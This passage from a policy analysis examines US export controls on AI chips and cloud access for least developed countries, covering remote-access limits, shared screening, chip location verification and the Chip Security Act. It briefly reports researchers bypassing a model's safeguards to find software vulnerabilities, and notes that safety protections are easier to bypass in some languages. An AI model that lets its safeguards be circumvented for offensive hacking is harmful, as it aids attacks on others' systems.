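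It does affect how the provider counts the customer. The hospitals alone would use only 3% of the limit, but a large Chinese customer at the same site could already have used nearly all of it. The donor should ask how much of the limit is left before buying the credits, although the provider may consider the answer confidential.

The provider also has to decide who the network's ultimate parent is. Churches run many Congolese hospitals, so the parent could be a diocese, a national church or a mission board abroad. If a charity in Brussels owned and directed the network, the network's use would probably not count towards the limit. A donor could not get the same result just by opening the account in its own name, because the rule also covers indirect access.

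Screening could become harder if some of the hospitals are in Goma, which the armed group M23 captured in January 2025. M23 is under US sanctions, so a provider may fear that serving those hospitals would indirectly help a blocked organisation. Treasury licences protect much humanitarian work, but the provider's lawyers still have to establish that they cover this service. If the credits expire after a year and the checks take four months, the hospitals lose a third of the credits' value, or about $167,000. The provider has already been paid, so it has little reason to hurry unless the contract extends the expiry date.

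Buying chips instead would be much harder. The network could buy 12 H100s with $500,000, but under the guidance summarised by Holland & Knight (2026), its supplier would need a licence even if the network kept the chips in Nairobi, because its head office is in Kinshasa.

The network could depend less on the cloud by adapting its X-ray model on rented H100s and then running it on a small T4 in each hospital. The T4 is below the threshold in entry 3A090. It uses about 70 watts, so a modest battery could keep it running through a power cut. After training, patients' images could also stay in the hospital.

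The training thresholds hardly matter here. If the hospitals spent an entire year's credits on training, they would use about 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That exceeds the EU's lower threshold, but a model that only reads X-rays or transcribes speech is outside the general-purpose category.

### How many chips could a $3 billion fund buy?

There were 44 least developed countries at the start of 2026. Dividing $3 billion equally among them gives each about $68 million. If each spends a quarter of its share on hardware, as assumed earlier, its $17 million would buy 426 H100s at $40,000 per installed chip, 568 at $30,000, or 341 at $50,000. Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal were due to leave the UN list on 24 November 2026, and without them each remaining share would be about 7% larger.

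Equal shares would be strange, though, because these countries differ so much in population. The alternative in this table gives each country the same amount per person, assuming the 44 countries have 1.2 billion people in total.

| Country | Approximate population | H100s with equal shares | H100s in proportion to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 110 million | 426 | 1,720 |
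| Malawi | 22 million | 426 | 340 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 426 | Less than one |

No US rule now limits the number of chips that Malawi or Tuvalu can buy for its own use. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would need a licence for even one chip, so it would more likely rent. Its hardware budget under the population formula is about $69 million. Spread over five years, that is enough to rent about 630 H100s at any one time, or 83% of the remote-access limit. The DRC, the most populous least developed country in D:5, could therefore use its whole share at one data centre without triggering the licence requirement, but only if the centre had almost no other D:5 customers, so using two centres would be safer.

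With newer chips, a buyer reaches the limit after spending less. Reaching 12 million TPP takes about $30 million of H100s, but only $20 million of B200s if each costs $60,000 installed. A fund that starts buying in 2028 could reach a limit that looked generous in 2026.

The destination rules affect more of the money. The nine least developed countries in D:5 would receive about 20% of the hardware budget (about $150 million) if the fund divided it equally among countries, and about 25% (about $190 million) if it divided it by population. Officials have reviewed licence applications for these countries with a presumption of denial. The fund can still spend this money on compute for them if it lets them rent, but probably can't if it pays only for machines that a country owns.

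### Do the controls entrench dependence?

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay on AI infrastructure and global justice, makes three arguments against American control of chips, models and cloud access. One draws on the philosopher Aaron James, who holds that trade must benefit all participants fairly. James argues that strict intellectual property rules are fair between rich countries but can deprive poorer ones of those benefits. By the same reasoning, a chip rule aimed at China can be unfair to an already disadvantaged country. This argument applies well to the Indonesian centre, because an American competitor next door would need no licence, but not to Malawi, whose university can buy the same chips as a British one.

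Another argument, based on Laura Valentini's work on coercion, is that powerful states and companies fail to treat people with equal respect if they restrict those people's options severely enough. The Congolese hospitals have a good claim here, since they had no part in the events that led to the arms embargo and no say in the chip rules. The severity of the restriction depends on the cloud providers, because a hospital loses little from the ban on buying chips if it can rent what it needs, but loses the whole project if every provider refuses it.

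The remaining argument follows Charles Beitz, who holds that economic interdependence creates duties of justice between countries. If compute is becoming as necessary as energy or water, countries should share it fairly. The analogy with water is imperfect because companies designed and built the chips, while water occurs naturally. The essay acknowledges this and bases its case on how necessary compute has become. This necessity is easier to show for computing power in general than for the largest clusters of the newest chips.

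The essay also rejects "balancing" justice against security, since some claims of justice may be strict. Yet it accepts that security concerns are legitimate and does not ask for unrestricted access. If the claims were strict, it would be hard to see why security could override them. Its practical advice is more persuasive. It recommends limiting controls to truly strategic technology, checking whether they work, and pooling resources in shared research centres. Such centres are close to the Indonesian project, which the November rule made harder.

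The essay relies mostly on philosophical and historical evidence, and it overstates one of the controls by suggesting that the Diffusion Rule would have kept people in some countries from using American models. The rule's control on models covered only the export of unpublished weights. But the essay is right that companies often go further than the law requires, as Bitdeer did when it later blocked all D:5 addresses.

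Governments have made related complaints. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building that called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Many developing countries co-sponsored it. China threatened countermeasures after the November rule and has an obvious interest in this argument, since its companies rent far more restricted computing power than all the least developed countries combined. The resolution's wide support is better evidence that poorer states share the concern, though it doesn't show how much any of them has lost.

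### Does loose access feed diversion?

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the November rule is meant to stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. Chinese companies did rent chips this way, including INF Tech in Indonesia. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, the Singapore company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Such rentals were mostly lawful before November, so they show that the gap in the rules mattered, but not that the operators were smugglers.

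These cases provide little evidence about small public projects. Smugglers would have to take every chip from 375 clusters the size of Malawi's to match Epoch AI's $3 billion estimate for Malaysia. A university would also struggle to explain the disappearance of 200 chips to its donors.

The concern is more serious for a large centre with spare capacity. If the Indonesian centre's members used only half of its chips, it could rent the other 500 to a Chinese company for about $11 million a year. Together with the 100 chips used by Myanmar's universities, this would still be under the limit. A centre with debts would welcome the income, and its managers might be tempted to rent out more or to avoid asking who owned a customer. A public purpose does not guarantee compliance either, since US authorities allege that a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI programme helped to divert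 servers.

There is a reasonable case for asking the Indonesian centre about its customers before it gets its chips. The case for treating it more strictly than an American company in the same city is weaker, because INF Tech rented its chips openly from a commercial data centre, and an American owner can have Chinese tenants too. Washington can, however, enforce its rules more easily against an American owner if something goes wrong.

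### Are power, skills and data bigger obstacles?

A third group of institutions puts less emphasis on chips. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on AI capacity in November 2026. The panel's co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The brief describes three routes: using existing AI systems, adapting openly available models, and building new ones. Countries can choose among them according to their problems and resources, and don't all need to develop frontier models.

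The panel's positive evidence comes mainly from narrow applications. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that systems designed for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. The evidence on general models is more mixed. They perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and users can bypass their safety protections more easily in some of those languages. The panel recommends test sets made with native speakers, so that a country can check how well a system works for its own people. The Congolese hospitals would then test the speech model on Lingala consultations before any doctor relied on its transcripts.

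The panel also found that data receives the least investment, although it has the highest reuse value, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). If transcribing an hour of Lingala speech takes ten hours of work at $5 an hour, a 1,000-hour collection would cost about $50,000, compared with $28,800 for the computing for the Lingala speech model described earlier. The recordings would still be useful for training the next model in five years, when the H100s would be close to obsolete.

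Electricity is the other obstacle. According to the World Bank, about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none. That figure measures household access, so it doesn't show whether a university in Lilongwe or Blantyre could run 200 chips, but a grid that cannot reach most homes is often unreliable for institutions too. *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the bank advised low-income economies to seize a "golden opportunity". If the window is narrow, waiting a year for a licence is a bigger problem.

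This position fits the Malawian project best. If the United States abolished its chip controls tomorrow, the university would save perhaps $20,000 and would still have to find $1.1 million a year to run the cluster. The position fits the Indonesian centre much less well, because Indonesia has electricity, engineers and a data-centre industry, and the centre lacks only the licence. The Congolese hospitals are in between. They need data and trained staff, but they can use a data centre in Johannesburg without a reliable national grid, and a provider can refuse them however well they prepare.

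The panel's favoured route also depends on access that providers can refuse. The panel says countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, local data and "rented compute". The United States had introduced its rule on rented computing power only days before. The rule allows rentals of this size, but a country still needs a provider willing to offer one.

### Delayed and refused licences

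The Cairo Review describes the clearest historical case of a delay, India's attempt to buy an American supercomputer in the 1980s. India wanted the machine largely to forecast the monsoon, on which millions of farmers depended. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. After years of debate, the Commerce Department licensed a mid-powered Cray in 1987. In 1989, officials faced the same question about Brazil and Israel.

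India's case supports parts of all three positions. The security concern was real, since a computer that can model the atmosphere can also help design weapons. The delay also set back a useful public project and gave India a reason to become less dependent. India set up a state computing centre, which produced the PARAM 8000 supercomputer in 1991. It could do this because it already had many engineers and could buy ordinary processors abroad. Malawi could not design a substitute for the H100 if it were refused a licence.

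Evidence from the present rules is harder to collect. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so the public learns of a refusal mainly when the applicant or a company talks about it. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since November, but this covers commercial deals, and such a count would miss a university that drops its plans after a supplier declines to quote. A UN fund could fill part of this gap by requiring each project to publish the dates it asked for a quotation, applied for a licence, received a decision and switched on its chips. The dates would also show how many months each project waited for electricity.

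## Sharing access without shipping chips

A project that borrows computing power doesn't ship chips itself, so it has no shipment to license. The chips stay with an operator that the US government already trusts, such as an American cloud company or an Italian public computing centre, and users log in from abroad. Some users need only a finished model, not access to chips.

| Arrangement | How a user applies | Who screens the user | What the user can run | Unit of use | Who can end access |
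|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated cloud credits | To the donor, then to the cloud company | Both | Almost anything the account allows | Dollars | Donor, cloud company or its home government |
| Public research computer | With a research proposal | Reviewers and the computing centre | The approved project | Chip-hours | The centre or its government |
| Shared regional centre | Through a member university or ministry | The member and the operator | Training or inference within the member's share | Chip-hours | The operator, the host government or, for new chips, Washington |
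| Model through an interface | By opening an account | The developer or a cloud company | Questions to a finished model, sometimes fine-tuning | Tokens | The developer, cloud company or home government |
| Open weights | By downloading a file | Usually nobody | Whatever the user's own or rented chips can handle | None | Nobody, once the user has the file |

### Schemes that already lend computing power

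The AI Hub that UNDP and Italy launched in 2025 lends computing power through its Compute Accelerator Programme. Start-ups and research teams from 14 African countries could apply, according to Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Opens for African AI Innovators*. The call published by Opportunities for Africans offered 20 places to ventures with products ready to run and 100 to earlier-stage ventures. The hub chose 120 from more than 300 applicants and supported them from November 2025 to April 2026, according to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution*.

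In February 2026, UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* reported 130 recipients and 1.5 million GPU hours of computing. Much of that computing was on Leonardo, a supercomputer run by the Italian university consortium CINECA. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi also reports $3 million in credits from Microsoft and Amazon, and says that more than 50 start-ups were running live workloads. The Standard attributes the 1.5 million hours to CINECA and the two cloud companies together, so that total may already include the credits.

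The average is about 11,500 chip-hours per venture, enough to run 16 chips for 30 days. Leonardo uses a version of the A100, which is about a third as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If an A100 costs $1.50 an hour and the credits were in addition to these hours, the average venture received computing worth about $40,000.

Only six of the 14 countries are least developed countries, and none is on the Commerce Department's D:5 list. Under the November 2026 rule, the hub has little reason to exclude D:5 countries. Over six months, 1.5 million hours is equivalent to about 340 A100s running continuously. Even if every venture had come from a D:5 country, their average use would have been about 14% of the remote-access limit.

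Switzerland lends much more, but mainly to its own researchers and their partners. The Swiss AI Initiative is offering 10 to 20 million GPU hours in 2026, according to its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration*. At $2.50 an hour, that is worth $25 million to $50 million. The chips are in Alps, a public supercomputer, and belong to the same generation as the H100. A large project must ask for more than 500,000 hours, the equivalent of running about 57 chips for a year. The third call for large projects awarded 8.5 million hours, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*.

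Researchers outside Europe can take part, but every team needs a key participant from a Swiss academic institution. For large grants, that participant must come from the group of federal institutes that includes those in Zurich and Lausanne. A charity, ministry or start-up can join as an additional partner but can't use the machine, according to the EPFL terms. A health ministry in Lilongwe could therefore help design a model on Alps without logging in. It might still benefit, because teams have to produce open results that others can use.

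The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), a Swiss-led initiative, tries to match projects in developing countries with supercomputers and experts, Swissinfo reports. This could help a researcher in Malawi who doesn't know anyone in Zurich. ICAIN began in 2024 with pilot projects, including one on weather prediction, according to CSC's *The International Computation and AI Network*.

Shared regional centres are less advanced. The Standard reports that an Africa Green Compute Coalition was unveiled at the Nairobi forum. Members in the five countries singled out by the November rule could avoid the wait for a licence by buying guaranteed hours from a US-headquartered operator. The contract should specify who gets the hours when demand is high, since the operator will earn more from commercial customers.

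### Screening each institution once

A provider matched with a user still has to check who the user is. The UN's matching proposal would be more useful if a broker did most of the checking once and several providers accepted the result. Shared screening of cloud customers has no obvious precedent, but it could work as follows.

1. A university, hospital or company sends the broker its founding document, the address of its head office, the names of its senior officers and any parent body, and a short account of its work.
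2. A referee confirms that the institution exists. This could be a national research network, a UN country office or two foreign universities, so that no government has the only say.
3. The broker checks the names against sanctions and export lists. It then issues a certificate, valid for a year, that states which country counts as the institution's headquarters under US export rules and how many chips it may use at once.
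4. A provider accepts the certificate in place of the papers. It repeats the automatic list check, because governments add names without warning.
5. The provider reports the institution's highest chip count and total hours each month, and the broker adds up the figures from all providers.

Suppose 1,000 institutions each approach three providers, and a check costs $500. Checking each institution once, instead of once per provider, would cut the total from $1.5 million to $500,000. Providers could also afford to serve small customers such as the student in Bangui, as long as her university already had a certificate.

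The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund could host the broker. Its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) describes a new arrangement under which outside partners can join UN projects after due diligence. Partners use their own resources, receive no UN money and have no vote on the project, so the arrangement would suit a cloud company donating credits. But donors had committed only $8.6 million to the whole fund by March 2026, and none of its funding windows is for compute.

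Providers could accept the certificates today, but US law would give them little protection if the broker made a mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security could state that a provider relying on a certificate in good faith has done its due diligence under the November rule, unless it knows something to the contrary. Issuing guidance would be quickest, though amending section 744.24 would be more secure. The Treasury would also need to issue a general licence for small amounts of research computing. If the government revived the identity checks in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), it would have to let cloud companies rely on the broker for those too.

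A contract can't transfer a provider's duties under sanctions law. If the Treasury fined a provider for serving a blocked person, the provider would have to pay and then claim the money back from the broker if its screening had missed the name. The institution would be liable for lying in its application, and the provider for miscounting chips or ignoring a warning. National courts generally can't hear claims against the UN unless it waives its immunity, so providers would probably prefer a separate non-profit broker with UN backing and its own insurance.

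Serving an institution in a D:5 country also requires checking that its rental fits under the data centre's limit. Suppose the University of Bangui, in the Central African Republic, wants 16 H100s for a month at a data centre in Johannesburg. If a Chinese company already rents 700 there, the limit leaves room for 57 more. The provider can confirm that 16 will fit without naming its other customer. If a request doesn't fit, the broker can try a public computing centre with few D:5 users, or a data centre in the United States, where the November rule doesn't count rentals.

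Data centres could also reserve a tenth of the limit, about 75 H100s, for certified institutions. This would cost nothing at a site with no Chinese customers. A provider that could rent those chips to a Chinese company would give up as much as $1.6 million a year in revenue, so donors might have to pay for the reservation.

### Finished models in place of chips

A clinic that wants summaries of its consultations can send text to a model on the developer's servers. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, 3 million tokens a day would cost about $3,300 a year. Renting four H100s to run a model with 70 billion parameters would cost $87,600 a year, even if the chips were idle at night. Renting would become cheaper only above about 80 million tokens a day.

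However, the clinic would depend on the developer for more than the price. The developer decides which countries to serve and when to retire a model, and patients' data leaves the clinic. If the model makes mistakes in Lingala, the clinic may not be able to retrain it.

Open weights avoid these problems but bring back the need for chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or 35 H100s, not counting working space. Renting five servers with eight chips each would cost $876,000 a year. A country that uses the largest open models doesn't depend on the developer but still depends on whoever owns the chips. A smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, is much easier to move between providers.

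### The licence letter of June 2026

The clearest case of a government withdrawing access involves Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American developer Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber-defence.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not affect Anthropic's other models. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access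 to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

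On 26 June, a further letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos for the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. Fable was available again the next day, after an interruption of almost three weeks.

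The letter's legal basis was doubtful. It treated use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier opinions on cloud software. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Such letters usually concern dealings with specific parties, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

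This order applied regardless of country group. A hospital in Nairobi lost Fable at the same moment as one in Berlin, and a broker's certificate would not have helped either. But the exemption of 26 June applied to a list of named organisations, so a broker could give officials a ready list of hospitals and universities if they issued another such order. The letter did not affect rented chips, so a Kenyan team running an open model on H100s in Johannesburg could have carried on.

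### What users keep when access ends

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government can withdraw a model used through a commercial interface at any time, and that customers usually have no contractual remedy. They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The poorest countries can't spend that much to replace lost AI access, so the objection to borrowed access is more serious for them.

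The other part of the objection is that users of borrowed machines don't learn to run a data centre, though they can learn to prepare data, adapt models and build products. The AI Hub offered only 20 places to ventures that were ready to run, yet more than 50 had live workloads, so some of the early-stage ventures must have made progress. But a venture that can't pay commercial prices when its six months end may have to switch off its product.

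UNDP is also testing an alternative to the large cloud companies. In August 2026 it announced pilots in five countries with the Swiss-based DFINITY Foundation, according to *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026). One possible project would analyse medical scans from about 200,000 patients while keeping the data under government control. DFINITY's founder warns of a "kill switch" in foreign clouds, though the warning also promotes his own technology. The pilots should show whether that technology is cheap and simple enough for a ministry to use.

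Supporters of borrowed access reply that open weights and rented chips are already enough for many purposes. A Swahili assistant for health workers is a good test of this claim because the computing it needs is easy to calculate. The team building it starts with an open model of 70 billion parameters and a billion tokens of Swahili text. It tries 20 versions, then runs the one it chooses on four H100s.

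| Work | H100 hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour | If access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt the open model, 20 attempts | 5,900 | $15,000 | The team keeps the versions it has saved elsewhere |
| Run the assistant for a year | 35,000 | $88,000 | The service stops until the team finds other chips |
| Train a similar model from scratch | 4.4 million | $11 million | The team keeps an unfinished model |

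The reply holds for adapting the model. An average AI Hub grant would pay for about 12 of the 20 attempts, and the team could finish elsewhere if the hub withdrew. Open models are weaker at some difficult tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a British and American government test of hacking ability, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. A national cyber-defence agency might need the better models, but a health worker asking about vaccine doses in Swahili needs accurate Swahili and medical facts much more than skill at such tasks.

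The reply does not hold for training a model from scratch. All 1.5 million of the AI Hub's hours would cover only about a ninth of the work, because Leonardo's chips are slower. The Swiss could supply enough, but one such model would take about half the hours they awarded in their third call for large projects.

The daily service is most exposed to a cut-off, and the team can prepare for one cheaply. Stored at four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 35 gigabytes, so it fits on two 32-gigabyte V100s, which the advanced-chip rules don't cover. Its answers would be slower and perhaps a little less accurate, but a ministry could store the chips with a copy of the model and train someone to start it.

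## Sending chips under verified conditions

Two V100s can run one assistant, but a country that wants to own enough computing power to train models needs export-controlled chips. If its supplier needs a licence, the country could ease fears of diversion by letting outsiders check after delivery that the chips are still where they should be. In return, it would want the licence to be granted faster.

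### Locating a chip by timing its answer

Recent Nvidia data-centre chips hold a secret cryptographic key with which each one can prove its identity. To check a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a short message. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

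greatest possible distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip delay therefore adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route. The delays in these examples are illustrative.

| Landmark server and chip | Round trip | Greatest possible distance | What the answer shows |
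|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Nairobi | 4 milliseconds | 600 km | The chip is not in China |
| Both in Hanoi | 2 milliseconds | 300 km | The chip could be in Vietnam, Laos or southern China |
| Johannesburg and Lilongwe, direct route | 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip is not in China |
| Johannesburg and Lilongwe, routed through London | 170 milliseconds | 25,500 km | The chip could be anywhere on Earth |

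Timing can only rule places out, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, the aim is to identify the country a chip is in. That is optimistic near a border, since ordinary timing could not distinguish Singapore from the nearby Malaysian city of Johor Bahru.

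The route through London is a problem especially for poorer countries. Internet traffic between two African countries sometimes passes through Europe, and an honest university in Lilongwe, Malawi, could not then show that its chips were not in Shenzhen. A landmark server in Malawi would solve this. Transformer estimates that each server would cost about $25,000 a year, or $1.1 million a year for one in each of the 44 least developed countries. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware.

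A chip can answer a location check only when it has power and a network connection. Timing its replies therefore can't reveal a theft from a warehouse until the chip fails to report from its destination, and a long power cut looks the same as a theft. A smuggler could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a very fast private line could make a distant chip seem closer, but only if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds instead of the speed of light.

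The largest gap in timing checks is that they don't show who is using a chip. The chips that INF Tech rented in Indonesia would have passed because they were where they were supposed to be.

Chips already abroad could probably be included. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of software engineers built a working prototype for the H100 in a few weeks with readily available software. The prototype does not show whether the same could be done for older A100s, which a donor might give away second-hand.

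Nvidia announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country a customer's chips are in. Nvidia is also developing timing checks that use its own servers, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Fleet Intelligence is optional, so smugglers will not install it, but a university could use it to reassure a supplier or bank.

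The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, but put nothing in writing. The prototype makes it hard to argue that the method can't work at all. It is still unclear how many false alarms it would produce across hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them on poor networks.

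### Inspectors, serial numbers and auditors

Avellar and Grunewald compare timing with older ways of checking where chips are. They rate both timing and visits as highly effective, but only timing as non-invasive.

| Check | Their rating | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | High | Can cover every chip, as often as needed | Says nothing about users |
| On-site inspection | High | Inspectors see the machines working | Expensive, and owners can stage equipment |
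| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Tests whether a particular chip was nearby | The owner loses the chip for days |
| Video inspection | Medium | Saves travel | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Shipping papers and serial numbers | Low | Show who should have each chip | Forged papers |

Inspectors need serial-number records to know what they should find, but matching numbers are weak evidence on their own. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already in China, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A careful inspector would have each sampled chip sign a message with its secret key, which a replica could not do.

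Inspectors can keep visits short by testing only a sample of the chips. If a university has secretly sold 100 of its 200 H100s, an inspector who tests five at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has sold only 20, the inspector needs to test 27 for a 95% chance.

With random returns, officials name a chip and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 GPUs, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year, which would be about one chip a year in a cluster of 200. But eight H100s commonly share a board, so removing one could mean shutting down a whole server, and a university in a provincial town might miss the deadline because of a cancelled flight. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the government lend owners a replacement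 from a reserve stock.

Private auditors could carry out most of these checks if the United States accredited them. They could also combine a visit with the audits of cloud customers discussed earlier. An auditor based in the region would cost less than one flown in from Washington. The auditor should not depend on the chip owner for future contracts, since an owner with something to hide would choose the least thorough firm.

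### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make checks like these compulsory. Members of both houses introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. One of the Act's sponsors then offered a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), for the annual defence bill.

Under that text, the Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip exported to or moved within a foreign country. The requirement would apply in Malawi, whose university can currently buy H100s without a licence. It would also apply in Germany, so it would not single out poorer countries, although the Secretary could set stricter checks for some regions or buyers.

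Besides timing, the mechanism could be site audits or regular statements from a reliable organisation that all the chips are accounted for. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let only American companies and their subsidiaries make such statements. Huizenga's text adds any organisation that the Secretary considers reliable, which could include a national research network. But its condition on continuous control of the chips still mentions only American companies, so it is unclear how a Malawian organisation would qualify.

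Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to require any physical change to the hardware or a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It does not ban such requirements either, because the Secretary would keep any other powers under export law. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. An owner in Nairobi would then need continuing permission to use a chip it had already bought.

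Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the inspections in the March version should be random instead of "periodic", since an owner who knows the date can move or borrow chips beforehand. Rehman, who has no legal training, also considers the deadlines too long. Huizenga's text keeps the "periodic" wording, but the Secretary could require random inspections in the regulations.

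Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that three chip measures might go into the defence bill, and Newsroom America names the Chip Security Act as one of them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills, and that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman had given the last approval they needed. Congress had not yet passed the package, and its final terms could differ from Huizenga's.

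If Huizenga's terms became law at the end of December, the Secretary would report to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and finish them by the end of the year. The July report would have to include any recommendations for relaxing the rules on where sellers can send chips with a security mechanism. These recommendations are the most obvious opportunity for a development exemption.

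### What the nuclear treaty gave its poorer members

Governments have traded access for inspections before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Article III requires these countries to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The article also bars members from supplying these countries with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless the safeguards apply.

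The benefit is in Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members able to do so must also help others develop peaceful uses, with attention to the needs of developing areas. The article sets no amounts and does not oblige any company to sell a reactor. In this respect it resembles the Global Digital Compact.

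The IAEA has helped poorer members set up radiotherapy, trace groundwater and control insects. In the 1990s, it helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly by releasing sterilised males. But in the early 2020s, its technical cooperation fund had a target of only about €90 million a year for roughly 150 countries and territories, or about €600,000 each. Contributions to that fund are voluntary, while members' compulsory dues pay for most of the inspections. Compute pledges could easily repeat this pattern, with verification better funded than the supply of chips.

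Access to nuclear power depended much more on money and diplomacy. Bangladesh's first nuclear power station relies on a Russian supplier and loan. India never joined the treaty and tested nuclear weapons, yet in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to let it buy nuclear fuel and technology for civilian use. A poor member that had accepted every inspection could reasonably question whether membership had given it any advantage over India.

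### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

The closest proposal for AI is the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The agreement is modelled mainly on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless an International AI Agency had found that the country met the agency's safeguards on training frontier models.

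Belfield would begin with a unique identity for each chip and a register of owners, which could start with reports from only six companies. Members would then add random audits and records of who was responsible for each chip at every stage. Security features in the chips, such as location checks and limits on how fast chips can exchange data, would follow. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last phase.

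The comparison with uranium is partly sound. Belfield notes that between six and 59 manufacturers make each type of controlled nuclear equipment, while one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. A small group of countries could therefore enforce the agreement, but this also weakens poorer countries' bargaining position. Under the nuclear treaty, they gave up the option of building a bomb, a concession the nuclear powers badly wanted. Malawi has no frontier AI laboratory to give up, and the agreement could work without its signature.

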